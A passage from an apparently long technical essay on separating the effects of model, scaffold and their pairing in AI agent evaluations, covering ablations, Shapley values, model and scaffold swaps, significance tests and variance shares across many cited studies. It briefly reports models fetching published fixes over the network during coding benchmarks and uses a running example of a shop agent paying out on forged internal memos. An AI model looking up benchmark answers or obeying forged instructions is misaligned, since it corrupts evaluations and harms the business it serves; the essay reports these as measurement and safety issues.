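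Adding the prompt fix alone lowers the failure rate by 20 points, and adding the tool fix alone lowers it by 10. The measured effects are larger when each fix is removed from the complete system. Failures rise from 5% to 30% without the prompt fix, a difference of 25 points, and from 5% to 20% without the tool fix, a difference of 15.

The accounts differ because the fixes work better together. Separately they remove 20 and 10 points, but together they remove 35. Adding each fix alone misses the extra 5 points, so the individual effects sum to 30. Taking either fix out of the full system loses those 5 points, so they are counted once for each fix and the effects sum to 40.

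The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a coalition among its members, splits the extra points. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ fixes and $v(S)$ the reduction in failures when the fixes in $S$ are present. The value of fix $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracketed term is what fix $i$ adds to the fixes already in place. The fraction is the share of all installation orders in which exactly those fixes come before it, so the formula averages a fix's contribution over every order. With two fixes there are two orders, and the prompt fix adds 20 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, for an average of 22.5. The tool fix adds 10 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, for an average of 12.5.

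| Account | Prompt fix | Tool fix | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding each alone | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Removing each from both | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Shapley value | 22.5 | 12.5 | 35 |

Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, explains that averaging over orders always gives the same result as dividing each joint effect equally among the components that produce it. The resulting Shapley values add up to the total change. A component that never changes anything gets zero, and two components that always contribute equally get the same value. The values are also linear, so a component's value for the average of two scores is the average of its values for each score.

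Even so, an engineer will often want one of the simpler numbers. A team that can make only one fix needs to know what each does alone. If both are installed and someone proposes dropping the tool fix to save money, the relevant number is 15. The Shapley value of 12.5 points is an average over two possible changes to the agent, and neither change produces exactly that amount. It is useful for dividing the whole improvement between the fixes, though even then the equal split is a convention.

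Removing one component at a time can mislead when two components do the same job. If either fix alone had cut failures from 40% to 5%, and both together had done no better, removing only one would have changed nothing. A team might conclude that both were useless and delete them, and failures would return to 40%.

In real scaffolds, the effects of removing components are sometimes nearly additive and sometimes overlap. Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on simulated science experiments and found that separately removing stored knowledge cards, action checks and memory lowered scores by 20.2, 14.8 and 14.3 points. Removing all three lowered scores by 47.5 points, close to the sum of 49.3. But these components could be disabled separately, and strong joint effects are perhaps least likely among such components.

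*Harness^2* (2026) reports that removing skills, scripts and prompts from an improved scaffold lowered the score with Gemini 3.5 Flash by 5.3, 3.7 and 1.5 points respectively. Those losses add up to 10.5 points, more than the whole improvement of 8.4 points over the original scaffold. The paper does not claim that the effects are additive, and if these groups make up the whole improvement, some of their effects overlap.

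Wang and colleagues also counted the error that each component was meant to prevent. When they removed the action checks, for example, the number of tasks with an action the checks would have blocked rose from 0 to 30 out of 241. These counts are better evidence of how a component works than a lower score alone.

Computing the exact Shapley value requires testing $2^n$ configurations, or 1,024 for ten components, each with enough runs to average out chance. Jansma shows that sampling random orders of the components requires fewer configurations. Twenty orders of ten components need at most 182, but this introduces some sampling error.

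### All 32 combinations of five components

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested every combination of five common components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each is a block of text in the system prompt. The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several articles. The score, F1, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much the agent's answer overlaps with the correct one.

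Over ten repetitions with different random seeds, the agent with tools alone averaged 0.233 and the agent with all five components averaged 0.177. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best combination was tools, structured reasoning and reflection, with an accuracy of 0.43 against 0.24 for all five components. That result comes from one run of 100 questions. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on HotpotQA, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.396 for tools alone and 0.398 for all five components.

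Liu infers that developers can assess components independently, because a model that gives each component a constant effect explains 91.6% of the variance among the 32 HotpotQA scores. This is hard to reconcile with Liu's other conclusion, that components often help in one combination and hurt in another. In the single-run table, adding structured reasoning to tools alone lowers F1 by 0.067, but removing it from the full scaffold lowers F1 by 0.068. Structured reasoning has a Shapley value of +0.028, which describes neither case.

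Setting tools aside resolves most of this tension. In a calculation from Liu's published scores, the presence of tools alone accounts for about 86% of the variance. Among the 16 combinations that include tools, constant effects explain only about 37% of the variance. The good fit therefore mainly reflects the gap between agents with and without tools, so it is little help to a developer who has already decided to use tools.

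Part of that gap is also an artefact of deleting the tool block, which contains the command for submitting an answer. Agents without tools therefore lacked the proper way to submit one. Liu acknowledges that the credit given to tools includes this effect.

Chance accounts for some of the reversals. The 16 scores with tools have a standard deviation of about 0.04, the same as the variation between seeds for tools alone. Liu's example of a component changing from harmful to helpful relies on a score of 0.254 for the combination of everything except memory, but that combination averaged 0.170 over ten seeds. A milder reversal remains in the averages, though it is small enough that it could still be chance. Adding structured reasoning lowers the score of tools alone from 0.233 to 0.215 but raises the score of tools with reflection from 0.193 to 0.220.

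Liu tried to rule out prompt length as the cause by comparing real components with meaningless padding of the same length. Two real components scored 0.198, and the padding scored 0.031. But agents without tools also score about 0.031, so the padding seems to have replaced the tools too. A better placebo would keep the tools and add padding of the same length as the planning instructions.

Larger models may respond differently. Adding reflection to tools lowered the score by 0.072 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and raised it by 0.072 with the 70-billion-parameter version, in one run each. The Haiku test covered only eight combinations and one seed, and its reporting is inconsistent. Liu puts every score between 0.395 and 0.398 but also describes a 5% loss from adding memory.

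The benchmarks date from 2018 and 2021, and the agents had only four steps. A strong model may gain little from planning or memory text on such short tasks. The Haiku result is therefore poor evidence that scaffolds no longer matter, especially as removing components still lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's score by several points in *Harness^2*. Liu does show, for one small model, that a full scaffold can perform worse than part of it.

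### The Claude Code complaints

The three changes behind the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 affected different parts of the scaffold. One added a limit on reply length to the prompt, one introduced a memory bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and one lowered the default reasoning effort that the product sent with each model call. Anthropic says its API, through which other companies use the models directly, was unaffected. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, concluded that the models were not to blame.

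The changes affected different users at different times:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April |
| Limits of 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final replies | 16 April | 20 April |

Together the three faults looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. The length limit took effect only after Anthropic had dealt with the other two, so a user who had trouble in both March and late April met different faults each time.

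Anthropic tested the length limit for several weeks before release and found no loss of quality. The 3% drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 appeared only in the broader evaluations, because an ablation can reveal only the kinds of failure its tasks can produce. Anthropic also says the limit reduced quality in combination with other prompt changes, so the drop may not be 3% with a different prompt.

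Anthropic gives no estimate of how much each change contributed to the complaints. It promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model and to continue removing lines one at a time to measure their effects. As both provider and integrator, it could inspect the model service and the scaffold. A software firm that rents a model from a provider could have run the same prompt ablation, but it would have had to rely on the provider's assurance that the model had not changed.

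## Swapping the model or the scaffold while holding the other fixed

An ablation changes one component of the scaffold, while a swap replaces the whole model or the whole scaffold and keeps the other fixed. A swap can show a team which of the two to search first, though it can't pick out a faulty line in a prompt. The team doesn't need to understand how the model or the scaffold works internally to run one.

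Suppose the firm that built the shop's agent runs the forged-note tickets through three models in each of three scaffolds. Each of the nine configurations has a failure rate $F(m, s)$, and comparing these rates narrows down the cause of the failures.

| Where wrong payments are common | What the pattern points to | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Every model, but only in one scaffold | That scaffold | A bad connection between that scaffold and the test |
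| Every model in every scaffold | The environment, task or grader | A weakness that all the tested models share |
| One model, in every scaffold | That model | A faulty setting or service through which every scaffold reaches that model |
| Some pairings and not others | The pairing of model and scaffold | Chance, if each configuration ran only once |

A firm that swaps only the model tests only one scaffold. If every model fails in it, the cause could be the scaffold, the environment or the task. The firm can distinguish the scaffold from the other two only by swapping the scaffold too.

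### Patterns that mislead

When most or all configurations fail a task, swapping models and scaffolds may not show whether the models share a weakness or the test is faulty. If all three models trust anything formatted like an internal memo, the agent will pay the forger in most configurations, even though the test is fair and a better model would refuse. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested several models and scaffolds on 45 hard programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and every configuration failed the same eight tasks in the first round. Those tasks may be too hard for current models, or their tests may reject correct repairs, as OpenAI found in many of the problems it audited in the same benchmark. Someone has to read the tasks to find out which, because more swaps among the same models won't distinguish the two explanations.

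When every model fails a task, the cause is sometimes the set-up. ComtradeBench tests whether an agent can download, clean and submit trade records from an unreliable data service. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which one task required the model to write out 750 records in a single submission, at about 54 tokens each. The submission needed roughly 40,000 tokens, but the output limit was 6,000 or 12,000, depending on the model. None of the six models tested scored above 0.13 out of 1.

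Even when swapping the model changes nothing, the models may differ in ways the scaffold masks. ComtradeBench's original scaffold handled the retries, removed the duplicates and submitted the result itself. On one task, seven models produced identical, correct submissions. Once the models had to make those decisions, their scores on the same task ranged from 0 to 1. An approval check in the shop's refund tool would similarly make every model look equally safe.

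Researchers can also be too quick to blame one model. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran four models through chains of coding requests in mini-SWE-agent, a very simple scaffold, and in three other scaffolds. GLM-5.3-Flash broke tests that it should have left working in 26% of chains under mini-SWE-agent and in 36 to 62% under the others. The paper calls this a property of the model. The model did break tests under every scaffold, but changing the scaffold could more than double the rate, so the problem looks at least partly like an effect of the particular combination of model and scaffold.

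### A common minimal scaffold or each model's own

Someone comparing two models can put both in the same simple scaffold to see which model does better there. They can also run each model in its native scaffold, the one its developer built or trained it with, to see which complete product does better. A provider might show that its model refuses forged notes in the provider's own scaffold, while the shop's firm shows that the same model accepts them in the shop's scaffold. Both results could be right. The firm could then move parts of the provider's scaffold into its own, one at a time, to find which one changes the result.

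A common scaffold isn't necessarily neutral, however simple it is. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested coding models in a minimal scaffold of their own, nano-agent, and in R2E-Gym, the native scaffold of the model DeepSWE-preview. These are averages over ten runs of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |
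| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |

Swapping one model for the other barely changes the score in R2E-Gym but changes it by 32 points in nano-agent. Neither column gives the "true" gap between the models. Devstral-2 may be a poor fit for R2E-Gym, or there may be a fault in how the two are connected, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

Models don't always do much better in their developer's own scaffold. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in two other scaffolds. The model solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in three runs with Claude Code, and 37 and 38 with the others. On 391 easier tasks, it scored about 2 points higher with Claude Code, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also did no better in DeepSeek's own scaffold than in general ones.

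### Unequal conditions

A general-purpose scaffold needs an adapter to take a coding test, which is code that passes it the task and collects its answer. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two adapters for OpenClaw with the same model on 350 tasks. The basic adapter had the model write its changes as a patch, a text format with exact line numbers, and 69% of the patches failed to apply. The full adapter let the model edit the files and then extracted the changes itself. The share of tasks solved rose from 19.3% to 71.2%, averaged over three runs. (Liu and Han cite figures from an earlier version, 19.1% and 73.4%.) A scaffold swap that used the basic adapter would have greatly underestimated OpenClaw's performance.

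The grader may also treat scaffolds differently. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a public ranking on which a general-purpose scaffold trailed one written for τ-bench's airline tasks by 13 points. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) traced the gap to the grader, which ran only when a conversation ended in one of a few recognised ways. The general scaffold often sent a closing message and stopped, so the grader scored only 51% of its conversations, against 98% for the other scaffold. The software recorded ungraded conversations as failures. Grading the missing conversations raised the general scaffold's accuracy from 30% to 43%, and the overall gap disappeared.

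Some configurations also have access to the answers. The same leaderboard dropped a third τ-bench scaffold because the worked examples in its prompt overlapped with the test tasks. Agents with network access can look up solutions, and *Glasseek* (2026) reports that several web-research models lost accuracy when researchers blocked these lookups.

Models differ in how often they look up the published repair. Before Liu and Han cut off network access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched it in 312 of 439 attempts, while Claude models did so in only 4 of 445. The DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that fetched it passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those that never used the network. Some of that gap may come from differences in task difficulty rather than copying. Still, a model swap under those conditions would partly have measured how often each model looked up the answer.

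An agent without network access may still be able to find later repairs to the code. Zheng and colleagues found such repairs in the version history of some test environments. After they deleted this history, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.

Leaderboard comparisons are limited because two entries often differ in both model and scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found many model-scaffold combinations missing from Holistic Agent Leaderboard data covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. *Pairing Matters* (2026) avoids these gaps by running every model it tests in all six of its scaffolds.

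### Reruns as the control

Liu and Han mainly asked whether swapping the scaffold changes results more than rerunning the same configuration. They used three production scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line and never compacts the history. Seven models attempted the 45 hard tasks in all three. The table shows how many they solved, with rerun results after commas.

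| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 (of 44) | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |

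No scaffold consistently solves the most tasks. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, but each of the three scaffolds solved 24 in the second.

Rerunning an agent and swapping its scaffold each changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks at the median. Swapping the model changed 26%. Chance affects scaffold swaps as much as reruns, so scaffold swaps should have changed more outcomes than reruns if the scaffolds themselves had mattered greatly.

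That comparison ignores which scaffold did better, though. If two scaffolds' results differ on six tasks, each may have done better on three, or one may have done better on all six. Liu and Han therefore checked whether the same scaffold did better on a task in both runs. With the two Qwen models, two scaffolds' results differed on a task in both runs in 12 cases. The same scaffold did better both times in 5 cases and the better scaffold changed in 7, about what chance would produce. When they compared the two models inside one scaffold, the same model did better both times in 10 of 15 cases, though these numbers are small.

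Four of the models also attempted the benchmark's other usable tasks, about 445 of them. For Claude Opus 5.5, the comparison covers the 391 tasks that all three scaffolds completed. Comparing three pairs of scaffolds on each of the four models gave twelve differences. For eight of these, the 90% interval lay entirely within 5 points of zero. The other four all involved OpenCode with a Qwen model.

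The largest gap was with Qwen3.8-27B, where OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points. OpenCode limited each response to 32,000 tokens and did not ask the model to continue after cutting one off. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. Claude Code cut off responses in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one of those attempts ended at the cutoff.

The explanation is plausible, but Liu and Han's tests of it were inconclusive. On 73 affected tasks, raising OpenCode's limit to 131,000 tokens increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, a gain that could be chance (p = 0.076). They also added Claude Code's prompt to continue to OpenCode and retried 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed after its last response was cut off or without changing any files. The success rate was 63%, but unmodified OpenCode reached 59% on the same tasks, so most of the recovery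 came from trying again.

The ranking of the two scaffolds can reverse with another model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, but by less than 2 on the larger set. A firm that chose its scaffold using one model's results could easily choose the wrong scaffold for the other model.

Scaffolds can matter more than Liu and Han's comparison suggests, because it covered three well-developed products on a kind of work they all handle well. Zheng and colleagues ran seven general-purpose scaffolds with three models, three times each, and found much larger gaps between scaffolds. Hermes Agent came first with all three models. With Qwen 3.6-flash, it solved 62.8% of tasks, while GenericAgent solved 38.5%.

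A small context window can also expose differences between scaffolds. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of one scaffold, one of which shortened old tool results and responded when the agent got stuck. With a window of 20,480 tokens, that version solved 72 of 169 tasks, while the other solved 43. With a wide window, the two scored about the same on that benchmark.

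### How small a difference a test can detect

When two configurations attempt the same tasks, the tasks that both pass or both fail don't help to separate them. McNemar's test therefore uses only the disagreements. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only the first configuration solved and $c$ the number that only the second solved. If neither is better, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least this uneven is

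$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c} \qquad (b \neq c).$$

When both scaffolds ran Claude Opus 5.5 on the 391 tasks, Claude Code solved 11 that mini-SWE-agent failed and failed 3 that mini-SWE-agent solved. The comparison depends on only these 14 tasks and gives $p = 0.057$, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The test needs at least six disagreements to reach significance at the 0.05 level, because five that all favour one side give $p = 0.0625$ and six give 0.031. On the 45 hard tasks, two runs disagreed on only about six. Liu and Han calculate that a true difference of 13 points on these tasks would reach significance about half the time, and that no difference, however large, would do so more than 62% of the time. Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which is called the test's statistical power. With 445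 tasks, a difference of about 5 points reaches that level.

The shop's firm would have the same problem with 45 tickets. If its present model wrongly pays on 8% of forged-note tickets and a stronger one on 1%, the first will make about four wrong payments and the second perhaps none, which is usually too few disagreements for the test. With 200 tickets, the firm should see about 16 wrong payments against 2, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

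A significant difference between scaffolds can come from one unusual run. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode were 0.2 points apart in the first run and 3.4 points apart in the second. The difference in the second run was significant after correction, but the difference over both runs was 1.8 points and not significant.

Repeating every task reduces this noise. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores from ten runs of the same configuration typically had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero, which should make its output predictable, did not remove the variation. With that much noise, detecting a true difference of 5 points with 80% power takes two runs of each configuration, a 2-point difference takes nine, and a 1-point difference takes 36.

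Individual outcomes can vary between runs even when the overall score is steady. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one configuration five times on 32 coding scenarios. The quality score had a standard deviation of less than 1 point out of 100, but 16 of the scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. If a swap turns one failed ticket into a success, the firm should rerun the original configuration on that ticket several times before crediting the new model or scaffold.

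### Similar pass rates, different costs

Swapping the scaffold can leave the pass rate almost unchanged and still change how many tokens the agent uses per solved task. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, once each. They divided all the tokens a configuration used, including those used on failed tasks, by the number of tasks it solved.

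| Scaffold | Pass rate (Qwen 3.6 Plus / MiniMax M2.5) | Tokens per solved task (Qwen 3.6 Plus / MiniMax M2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% / 38% | 28,000 / 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% / 46% | 841,000 / 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% / 46% | 1,148,000 / 1,547,000 |

For the same model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points, which could be chance on so few tasks. Token use differed by a factor of about 40.

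That factor is probably too high, although Vats and Golev consider it robust. Goose averaged 18 turns per task with Qwen, so its reported total is roughly 750 tokens per turn. That is hardly enough for the instructions, let alone a history that grows with every turn. The same calculation gives over 16,000 tokens per turn for OpenHands-SDK, so Goose's counter probably leaves out much of the input. The gap between OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, a factor of 1.4 to 1.8, is more believable.

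Vats and Golev also conclude that each scaffold fails in its own way, whichever model it runs. The clearest evidence is that OpenHands-SDK accepted wrong solutions 6 times with Qwen and 8 times with MiniMax, while the other scaffolds never did. The evidence for other kinds of failure is weaker. For example, OpenCode never ran out of turns, but it was the only scaffold without a turn limit.

Liu and Han used a single price list for each model and found smaller differences in cost. The most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but 3 to 4 times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every call, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Yet mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took 141 steps there and 104 in Claude Code.

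Higher token use can lower a scaffold's pass rate when there is a token limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds each solved between 82.7% and 82.9% of the larger task set in their first runs. Liu and Han then reclassified every attempt that had produced more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure. Claude Code's rate fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7%. They did not rerun the agents under a real limit, and the agents might have worked differently under one.

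## How much depends on the model, the scaffold and their pairing

Once a team has a success rate for every model in every scaffold, it can calculate how much of the variation comes from the models, how much from the scaffolds and how much from particular pairings. Published estimates range from nearly all of it coming from the models to most of it coming from the scaffolds. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences between tasks, which depend on different parts of an agent, and some comes from what researchers chose to compare.

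### Main effects, residuals and variance shares

Let $Q_{ms}$ be the success rate of model $m$ in scaffold $s$. Let $\bar Q_{m\cdot}$ be that model's average over all scaffolds, $\bar Q_{\cdot s}$ the scaffold's average over all models, and $\bar Q$ the overall average. A main effect is the distance between one of these averages and the overall average:

$$\alpha_m = \bar Q_{m\cdot} - \bar Q, \qquad \beta_s = \bar Q_{\cdot s} - \bar Q.$$

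The interaction residual is the part of a configuration's score that the two main effects fail to predict:

$$\gamma_{ms} = Q_{ms} - (\bar Q + \alpha_m + \beta_s).$$

Suppose two models in two scaffolds have these success rates:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Model B | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The models' main effects are +5 and −5 points, and both scaffold effects are zero. The main effects alone predict that model A succeeds 70% of the time in either scaffold. It succeeds 80% and 60% of the time, so its residuals are +10 and −10, and model B's are −10 and +10. Switching scaffolds changes each model's success rate by 20 points, but someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the scaffold makes no difference.

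To get variance shares, square the effects and add them up over all configurations:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{m,s}(Q_{ms}-\bar Q)^2}_{500} = \underbrace{\sum_{m,s}\alpha_m^2}_{100} + \underbrace{\sum_{m,s}\beta_s^2}_{0} + \underbrace{\sum_{m,s}\gamma_{ms}^2}_{400}.$$

The model accounts for 20% of the variation, the scaffold for none and their pairing for 80%. If each configuration runs several times, a fourth term measures the variation between runs. With only one run each, that variation ends up in the residuals and inflates the pairing's share.

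Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) use this decomposition in *MedicalHarness* and prove that the average variance from swapping the scaffold under a fixed model depends on the scaffold and pairing terms together. The average variance from swapping the model depends on the model and pairing terms. In the example, the variance is 100 for swapping the scaffold and 125 for swapping the model, so the scaffold swap matters almost as much even though the scaffold's own share is zero.

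### Evidence that the model matters most

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) tests agents on tasks that professionals had done in their own work. On 152 of these tasks, 14 models running in the OpenClaw scaffold had pass rates from 4.3% to 21.1%, a spread of 16.8 percentage points. Pass rates differed by at most 4.9 points among five scaffolds running GPT-5.5, and by at most 7.2 points among three running Claude Opus 4.7. The paper concludes that the choice of model produces roughly three times as much spread as the choice of scaffold, at least among well-engineered scaffolds.

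That ratio probably overstates how much depends on the model, because a range tends to grow with the number of things compared, and the 14 models include some weak ones. The five best models in OpenClaw differ by only 7.0 points, about as much as the scaffolds do. The same results also include a large exception, GPT-5.4, which passed 20.5% of the tasks in OpenClaw but 7.2% in Codex, the scaffold OpenAI built for its own models.

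A second result looks even more one-sided. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in the programming benchmark that OpenAI had audited. They ran three open-weight models, which anyone can download, in three scaffolds on the new version's 642 tasks. The task explained 31.7% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29% and their pairing 0.36%. None of these explained the remaining 65%.

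The scaffold's share is so small partly because it is a share of the variance in single attempts, which is large because each attempt either passes or fails. If an agent succeeded 50% of the time in one scaffold and 60% in another, most teams would want the second, but the choice of scaffold would explain only about 1% of the variance in single outcomes. Decomposing the variance in the nine configurations' pass rates instead removes the differences between tasks and most of the random variation. Doing this with Dan and colleagues' published rates gives shares of about 80% for the model, 9% for the scaffold and 11% for the pairing.

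Two of the three models also solved over 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so their scores could vary little between scaffolds. The third, Inkling, solved 91.6% in OpenCode and 84.1% in a scaffold called Pi. Its failure rates, which an attribution has to explain, were 8.4% and 15.9%.

Wang and colleagues provide better-balanced evidence that the model matters more than the scaffold. They ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds, three times each, on 107 medical tasks such as calculating risk scores from patient records and resolving insurance denials. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the scaffold for 12%, the pairing for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. With all five models included, changing the model moved scores more than changing the scaffold did on every kind of task.

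The scaffolds mostly affected whether the agent answered at all. On clinical calculations and questions about long patient histories, the share of episodes that ended with an answer varied by up to 54 percentage points between scaffolds. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, the ZeroClaw scaffold hit the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 calculation episodes. On the questions that an agent answered in every scaffold, its average score usually varied by only 2 to 6 points. A team comparing two scaffolds should therefore count missing answers separately from wrong ones before judging how well the model reasons in each.

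### Evidence that the scaffold matters most

Zhang and colleagues argue in the position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the scaffold often has more influence than the model. They limit the claim to long tasks and to leading models of comparable ability. They reason that a better model makes fewer mistakes, but the scaffold determines how soon evidence of a mistake reaches the model and how much relevant information is still in the context by then. These differences accumulate over a long task.

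On the original SWE-Bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.9% to 55.4% when it moved from that scaffold to Claude Code. The scaffold comparison covers only one model and two scaffolds, and many of the benchmark's tasks are faulty, but it shows that changing the scaffold can affect a score more than switching between closely matched models.

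They also cite larger gaps from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for models released in 2025. On 50 programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold designed for coding, and 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini scored nearly 48 points lower in the general-purpose scaffold. Some of this difference may come from how the general-purpose scaffold connects to the test, which caused its lower scores on the leaderboard's airline tasks.

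Newer agents can show gaps just as large when a task stresses something their scaffolds handle differently. In *When Agents Fail*, a different team, Zhang and colleagues, tested four models in four scaffolds on LOCA-Bench, whose 75 tasks require an agent to keep track of information through very long histories. These are average success rates over four runs:

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
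|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 20.7% | 31.0% | 29.0% | 50.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 24.0% | 21.0% | 12.7% | 87.0% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 8.3% | 27.7% | 34.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 8.7% | 21.0% | 15.0% | 36.3% |

Every model did best in Codex CLI. Qwen, the weakest model in Codex CLI, outscored every model in every other scaffold. If an agent loses track of its work on tasks like these, trying another scaffold is a sensible first step.

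### Evidence that the pairing matters most

The advice to use Codex CLI would be bad for MiniMax M3 on other work. Codex CLI was the model's best scaffold for long histories but its worst for programming. On 45 hard programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 30.56% in Codex CLI and 62.78% in OpenCode.

The programming results include a real version of the two-by-two example. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax in Codex CLI, 36.1% to 30.6%, but lost to it in OpenCode, 32.2% to 62.8%. For these four configurations alone, the residuals are about 9 points in size. Someone who tested both models only in Codex CLI would choose the weaker one for OpenCode.

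Zhang and colleagues analysed 52,168 trajectories on six benchmarks. They publish interaction residuals only for valid completion (a normal ending with a gradable result), not for task success. For Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI, the residual was −17.6 points on the programming tasks and +14.4 on LOCA-Bench, but averaged +0.1 across all six benchmarks. Averaging over benchmarks can therefore hide an interaction, as averaging over models does.

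*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested directly for an interaction between model and scaffold and found one. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 general questions that call for web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning, with three attempts at each. The scaffolds were a plain loop, one in which the model takes turns as planner, actor and rater, and one in which the model writes a plan and a fresh call then carries it out.

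On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the plain loop and 84% with the three roles. These scores exclude runs spoiled by a defect in the software connecting to Anthropic's API. Counting those runs as failures cuts the gap from 28 points to 14. The plain loop also had different tools, including a web browser instead of a search tool, which may explain part of the gap.

The other two scaffolds had identical tools, so they give a cleaner comparison. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 86.0% when it planned first and 75.2% with the three roles. But on the easier questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% when it planned first, the lowest of its three scores.

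A single bad pairing of model and scaffold can lower a score far more than the choice of scaffold usually does. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks. For nine of the models, the average score out of 100 varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points between scaffolds. For Qwen3.8-27B it varied by 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose, where the model kept trying to call file-reading tools that Goose did not offer.

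A bad pairing can ruin an agent, but a model doesn't necessarily need its own scaffold. Yao and colleagues chose a scaffold for each model using some of the tasks, then tested the choices on the rest. Compared with using one scaffold for all the models, this changed average scores by at most 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points.

Zhang and colleagues tried something similar by choosing a scaffold from two models' results and applying it to a third. They chose OpenCode each time. It was the best scaffold for two of the models and less than 3 points below the best for the third on their 100-point index of overall fit. But the index averages six benchmarks, and a firm whose work resembled LOCA-Bench would have lost a lot of performance by choosing a scaffold this way.

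### How the choice of models and scaffolds changes the answer

A variance share applies only to the set of models and scaffolds compared, often called the panel. Adding a weak model raises the model's share, and adding a poor scaffold raises the scaffold's, even if nothing else changes. The table shows this effect using shares calculated from Yao and colleagues' published general-task averages, first with all ten models and then without the weakest ones. Each configuration ran only once, so the last column includes chance variation.

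| Models included | Model | Scaffold | Pairing and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 51% | 11% | 38% |
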